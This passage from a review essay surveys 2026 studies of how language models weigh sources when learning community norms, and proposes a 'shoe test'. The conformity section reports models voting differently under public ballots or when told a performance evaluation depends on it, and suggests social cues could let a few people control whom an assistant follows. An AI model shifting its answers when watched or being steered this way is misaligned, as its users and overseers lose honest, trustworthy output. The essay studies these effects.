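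These models were small, with at most 9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The largest current models may do better, though in the one family that Hu and Qu tested at three sizes, the larger models were more easily swayed. The models had also already answered the test questions correctly. A model asked about an unknown island does not already know the answer, so it should change its estimate when given a claim, and only the size of the change can be wrong.

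*The Culture Within* (2026) used norms instead of facts. Three models were given text about a country, then a norm that contradicted what they would otherwise have said about it. When the norm appeared as a plain sentence, a model from the Qwen family resisted it in 48.0 per cent of answers, and models from the Llama and Gemma families in 18.0 and 15.2 per cent. When the same words followed "According to a guide to local customs", resistance was between 5.0 and 7.5 per cent for all three. The low unsourced figures for Llama and Gemma fit Hu and Qu's result, but the Qwen results show that naming a source can greatly reduce resistance.

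Accepting a norm from a guidebook may be reasonable, because guidebooks are usually more reliable than stray sentences. The experiment did not specify how reliable the guide was, so it measured how much the source influenced the AI systems but could not establish whether that influence was appropriate.

### Rank and expertise

Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, tested whether models give extra weight to experts. They gave four models (Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1) 300 yes-or-no questions from each of three collections. Two collections are factual, one testing reading comprehension and the other multi-step reasoning. The third, ETHICS, requires moral judgements. Before answering, a model read that one, three, five or nine friends, experts or other language models had all given the same answer, which was right half the time.

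With nine unanimous sources, the models gave the wrong answer that they had read this often:

| Questions | After nine experts | After nine language models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| Reasoning | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| Moral judgement | 63.9% | 38.7% |

Friends' opinions had about the same effect as those of other language models. The gaps between the columns are more informative than the percentages, because the models would have made some of these errors anyway. On the moral questions, the models were wrong 13 to 38 per cent of the time without reading anyone's opinion.

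In a second experiment, one person and one language model gave opposite answers. The models being tested rarely changed their own answers, but when they did, they moved towards a human expert's answer in 91 per cent of cases on reading comprehension, 95 per cent on reasoning and 81 per cent on moral judgement. When the person was a friend, they moved towards the friend's answer in only 28 to 40 per cent of cases.

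These experts were no more accurate than a coin toss, but each prompt contained only one question, so the models had no way to tell how often the experts were right. In ordinary life, it is sensible to trust experts more than friends. The experiments therefore show that the models defer to experts, but not that they defer too much, which is why the shoe test states how reliable its speakers are.

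The moral questions in ETHICS also don't test the learning of a community's norms. The models gave their own verdicts on whether something was acceptable, and Bajaj and Tiganj compared these with fixed labels. An expert's opinion may be good evidence about what is right but poor evidence about what Flarps think, so a model could defer to experts on moral questions and still weigh their opinions sensibly when learning the Flarps' norms.

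Expertise also differs from authority. *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) compared two ways of giving one AI agent higher status than another. Describing its credentials produced an asymmetry of 6 per cent, small enough to be chance. Assigning explicit ranks and stating whose "judgment takes precedence" produced an asymmetry of 35 per cent between agents running on the same model. The larger asymmetry could simply be obedience, since the second description amounts to an instruction. The prompt for the shoe test should therefore describe the boss only as the owner of the shop. If it also said that his word is final, a large shift would not show that the model had mistaken his rank for knowledge of private opinions.

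A coffee-shop boss's influence may also depend on the topic. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), models rated the credibility of deliberately meaningless statements attributed to a scientist or a spiritual leader. People had found the scientist more credible, but the models favoured the spiritual leader. The spiritual leader's advantage came mainly from the vocabulary, and his ratings fell sharply when the statements borrowed the language of physics. A model might similarly give the boss extra weight when he talks about shoes and customers but not when he talks about funerals. The tester should include statements from the boss on several topics before concluding that a model defers to bosses in general.

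A model may also give answers that please the user. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) separates deference to a source from agreement with the user by attributing the same wrong answer to a factual question to a verified expert in one prompt and to the user in another. If the traveller types "I'm sure they require shoes", a model may agree for reasons unrelated to the Flarps, so the user in the shoe test should never express an opinion.

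### Pressure on the model and pressure on the speaker

Language models can also change their answers under pressure. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, had six models vote, in an imaginary meeting of 20 people, on whether to display bananas or apples in a room. They told each model that it privately preferred one fruit and that some colleagues preferred the other. Neither fruit was the right answer, so a model had little to learn from its colleagues' preferences. The researchers collected 120 votes in each condition.

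Four of the six models sided with their colleagues more often when the ballot was public than when it was secret. Five did so when the prompt added that the vote would affect a later performance evaluation. GPT-5.1 hardly responded to a public ballot but responded strongly to the evaluation. The largest Llama model voted with its colleagues every time once its name was on the ballot, while the smallest Llama model responded to none of these conditions.

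Bito and colleagues also tried to make the model conform to a particular speaker. They either gave it an invented history in which other people had strongly endorsed that speaker, or gave a new speaker the same colour of shirt as someone with such a history. They conclude that such small social details may make it possible to control whom a given model follows. If so, a few people who praise each other in the office chat could gain influence over an assistant without saying anything about the norm.

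The models in this experiment were in Demarcus's position, not the traveller's, so the results do not show whether a model that votes differently when its name is on the ballot recognises that other people do so too. The results do bear on Olson's "As Reliable as Me" hypothesis, which he thought machines might be unable to use because they have never feared a boss. A machine could record how often it votes for its own preference in a public ballot and use that rate as its estimate of other people's reliability. The largest Llama model would then conclude that nobody is ever honest in public, and the smallest would make no allowance for publicity, so at most one of them could be right about the Flarps.

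None of these studies directly tests how models weigh what people say about norms under pressure. *The Culture Within* varied the source of a norm but not how freely the source could speak. Bajaj and Tiganj varied expertise, and Bito and colleagues put pressure on the model itself. An experiment would fill this gap if it asked a model what the community believes, and compared its answers when an employee speaks while watched and when the same employee speaks in private. Nobody has yet measured whether language models fail to allow for pressure, which is the fault that matters most for Demarcus.

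### Learning from punishments

Newcomers also learn norms by watching what people do and what gets them into trouble. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) put models into small simulated places, such as a café, with 6 to 10 agents in each. A hidden rule applied to everyone. The 50 rules used were arbitrary, so that a model couldn't know them from its training. One required everyone to leave by the left door, and another required the queue to bend to the right. A red X appeared over any agent that broke the rule. The model had 200 steps to work out the rule, and then had to run errands without breaking it.

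The best of the seven models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, finished its errands without a violation in 55.3 per cent of trials. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 44.0 per cent, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24.0 per cent, and four smaller models in between 0 and 3.3 per cent. When GPT-5.6 Sol was told the rule, it reached 90.7 per cent, so the errands themselves were not the main difficulty. People reached 88.0 per cent, but this figure uses the best performance on each rule, not the average.

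Throughout the learning period, the models wrote down their guesses about the rule. The guesses improved most after a model broke the rule itself, less after it saw another agent punished, and hardly at all after it saw agents behave correctly. At one point, GPT-5.6 Sol guessed that agents had to keep their distance from members of other groups. It saw others break this imaginary rule 173 times without punishment, but dropped the guess only after it was penalised itself. A traveller who learned this way would see Demarcus shout at another customer and still not put shoes on until he shouted at the traveller too.

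Part of this difference may come from the design. The prompt explicitly pointed out the newcomer's own punishments, and the model's memory held only the last ten steps plus a few earlier ones that had led to punishment, so a long record of other agents' good behaviour was harder to use. Still, after further training on some of the rules, a small model was only slightly more responsive to other agents' behaviour than before when it met new rules.

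In NormGym, a norm is a rule that a community enforces. Nobody mentions the rule, every punishment is correct, and no agent has private opinions. A good score would show that a model can learn what happens to barefoot customers, but not that it can tell Demarcus dislikes the rule he enforces.

Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) came closer to separating the two in *Reading the Room*. Two AI agents discussed exam questions with a newcomer, but shared their reasoning only if its messages followed a hidden norm, such as including a star symbol or writing "drendal" instead of "and". Otherwise they replied "No response." There were 48 norms. A newcomer given only a record of earlier discussions mostly failed to learn them, even when it used a leading model, so the researchers added components that looked for norms and edited the newcomer's messages to follow them.

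One of these components records the newcomer's current estimate of the norm and, for each of the other agents, estimates of what that agent believes the norm to be and how it passes the norm on and enforces it. Such a record could show that Demarcus enforces the shoe rule but probably doesn't believe in it. However, both agents in the experiment knew the norm and enforced it faithfully, so the experiment could not show whether the component would detect a difference between an agent's beliefs and its enforcement.

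The researchers checked whether newcomers could tell an enforced norm from a personal habit. They gave individual agents quirks that nobody enforced, such as using a triangle symbol. Newcomers copied the quirks along with the norm, and those that followed the norm best tended to copy the most. Components that took the refusals into account copied somewhat less. In one case, the norm required only a single symbol, but the system's learned description of it also included a triangle, the word "side" and the made-up word "velmish". When the quirks became a burden, such as opening with a sonnet under a 200-word limit, most newcomers kept copying them and then did worse at both the norm and the exam questions.

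An assistant with this fault might see Demarcus and two colleagues wearing blue shoes and conclude that blue shoes are compulsory. This mistake is different from misjudging a speaker, but the result would look similar, because the assistant would infer a rule that hardly anyone on the island holds.

### A community with bad norms

Even an AI system that weighed every speaker perfectly could learn terrible norms. Olson tested this with Companion, the reasoning system in which he implemented his theory. Unlike a language model, Companion works from explicit facts and rules, so he could see why it reached each answer.

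Olson took 109 acts from psychological studies of moral and conventional transgressions. Of these, 34 were moral, such as hitting someone, and 75 were conventional, such as eating with one's fingers. The perfect score mentioned earlier came from the Normal World, where Companion received statements with the usual verdicts. In the Inverted World, every verdict was reversed, and people said that others should hit one another and talk back to their teachers. Olson then queried Companion about which acts it classed as required, optional or forbidden. One version of Companion adopted the community's beliefs. The other first applied seven moral axioms and used the community's beliefs only if the axioms gave no verdict.

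| Inverted World | Without moral axioms | With moral axioms |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected the community's verdict on moral acts | 0 of 34 | 28 of 34 |
| Learned the community's conventions | 75 of 75 | 74 of 75 |

The version without axioms correctly learned what people in the community believed, but it also adopted those beliefs and so ended up approving of theft and killing. Better weights could not have prevented this, because when speakers are candid and agree with one another, more accurate weights only make a learner more certain that the community approves of hitting people. A learner needs the moral axioms only for the separate step of adopting a norm.

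Six of the axioms prohibited harming people, lying, treating people unfairly, breaking agreements, restricting people's freedom and keeping them from things they need. The seventh was a duty to help. The prohibitions blocked all 27 of the bad norms they should have blocked, but the duty to help blocked only one of seven. If harming people is forbidden, then so is every particular way of harming them, such as hitting. But a duty to help doesn't imply a duty to help in any particular way, so Companion accepted statements such as "you should not help someone that is injured". Olson suggests adding more specific duties, such as a duty to help anyone who is unconscious.

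The axioms occasionally interfered with harmless conventions. For example, Companion rejected the norm that students should talk back to teachers, because its background knowledge linked talking back to harm.

The experiment's setup favoured the axioms. Olson wrote the axioms himself, added 120 facts and 20 rules to Companion's background knowledge, and where the original studies disagreed about whether an act was moral or conventional, he chose the label that fitted the axioms. The experiment also provides little evidence about weighing speakers. Every statement had the same reliability and no speaker was under pressure, so Companion never had to decide between speakers like Mary and Demarcus.

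The shoe test could also include a bad norm. The tester changes the sentence to "You have to overcharge tourists", keeps the same speakers and rates of honesty, and asks in separate conversations how many islanders believe it and whether a newcomer should do it. Answers to the first question should match those for shoes exactly. If a model's estimate is lower because the norm is bad, the model has confused honesty with good morals, the mistake Olson and Forbus found in their own idea of moral trust. A model that advises the newcomer to overcharge tourists because the islanders approve has made the same mistake as Companion without its axioms.
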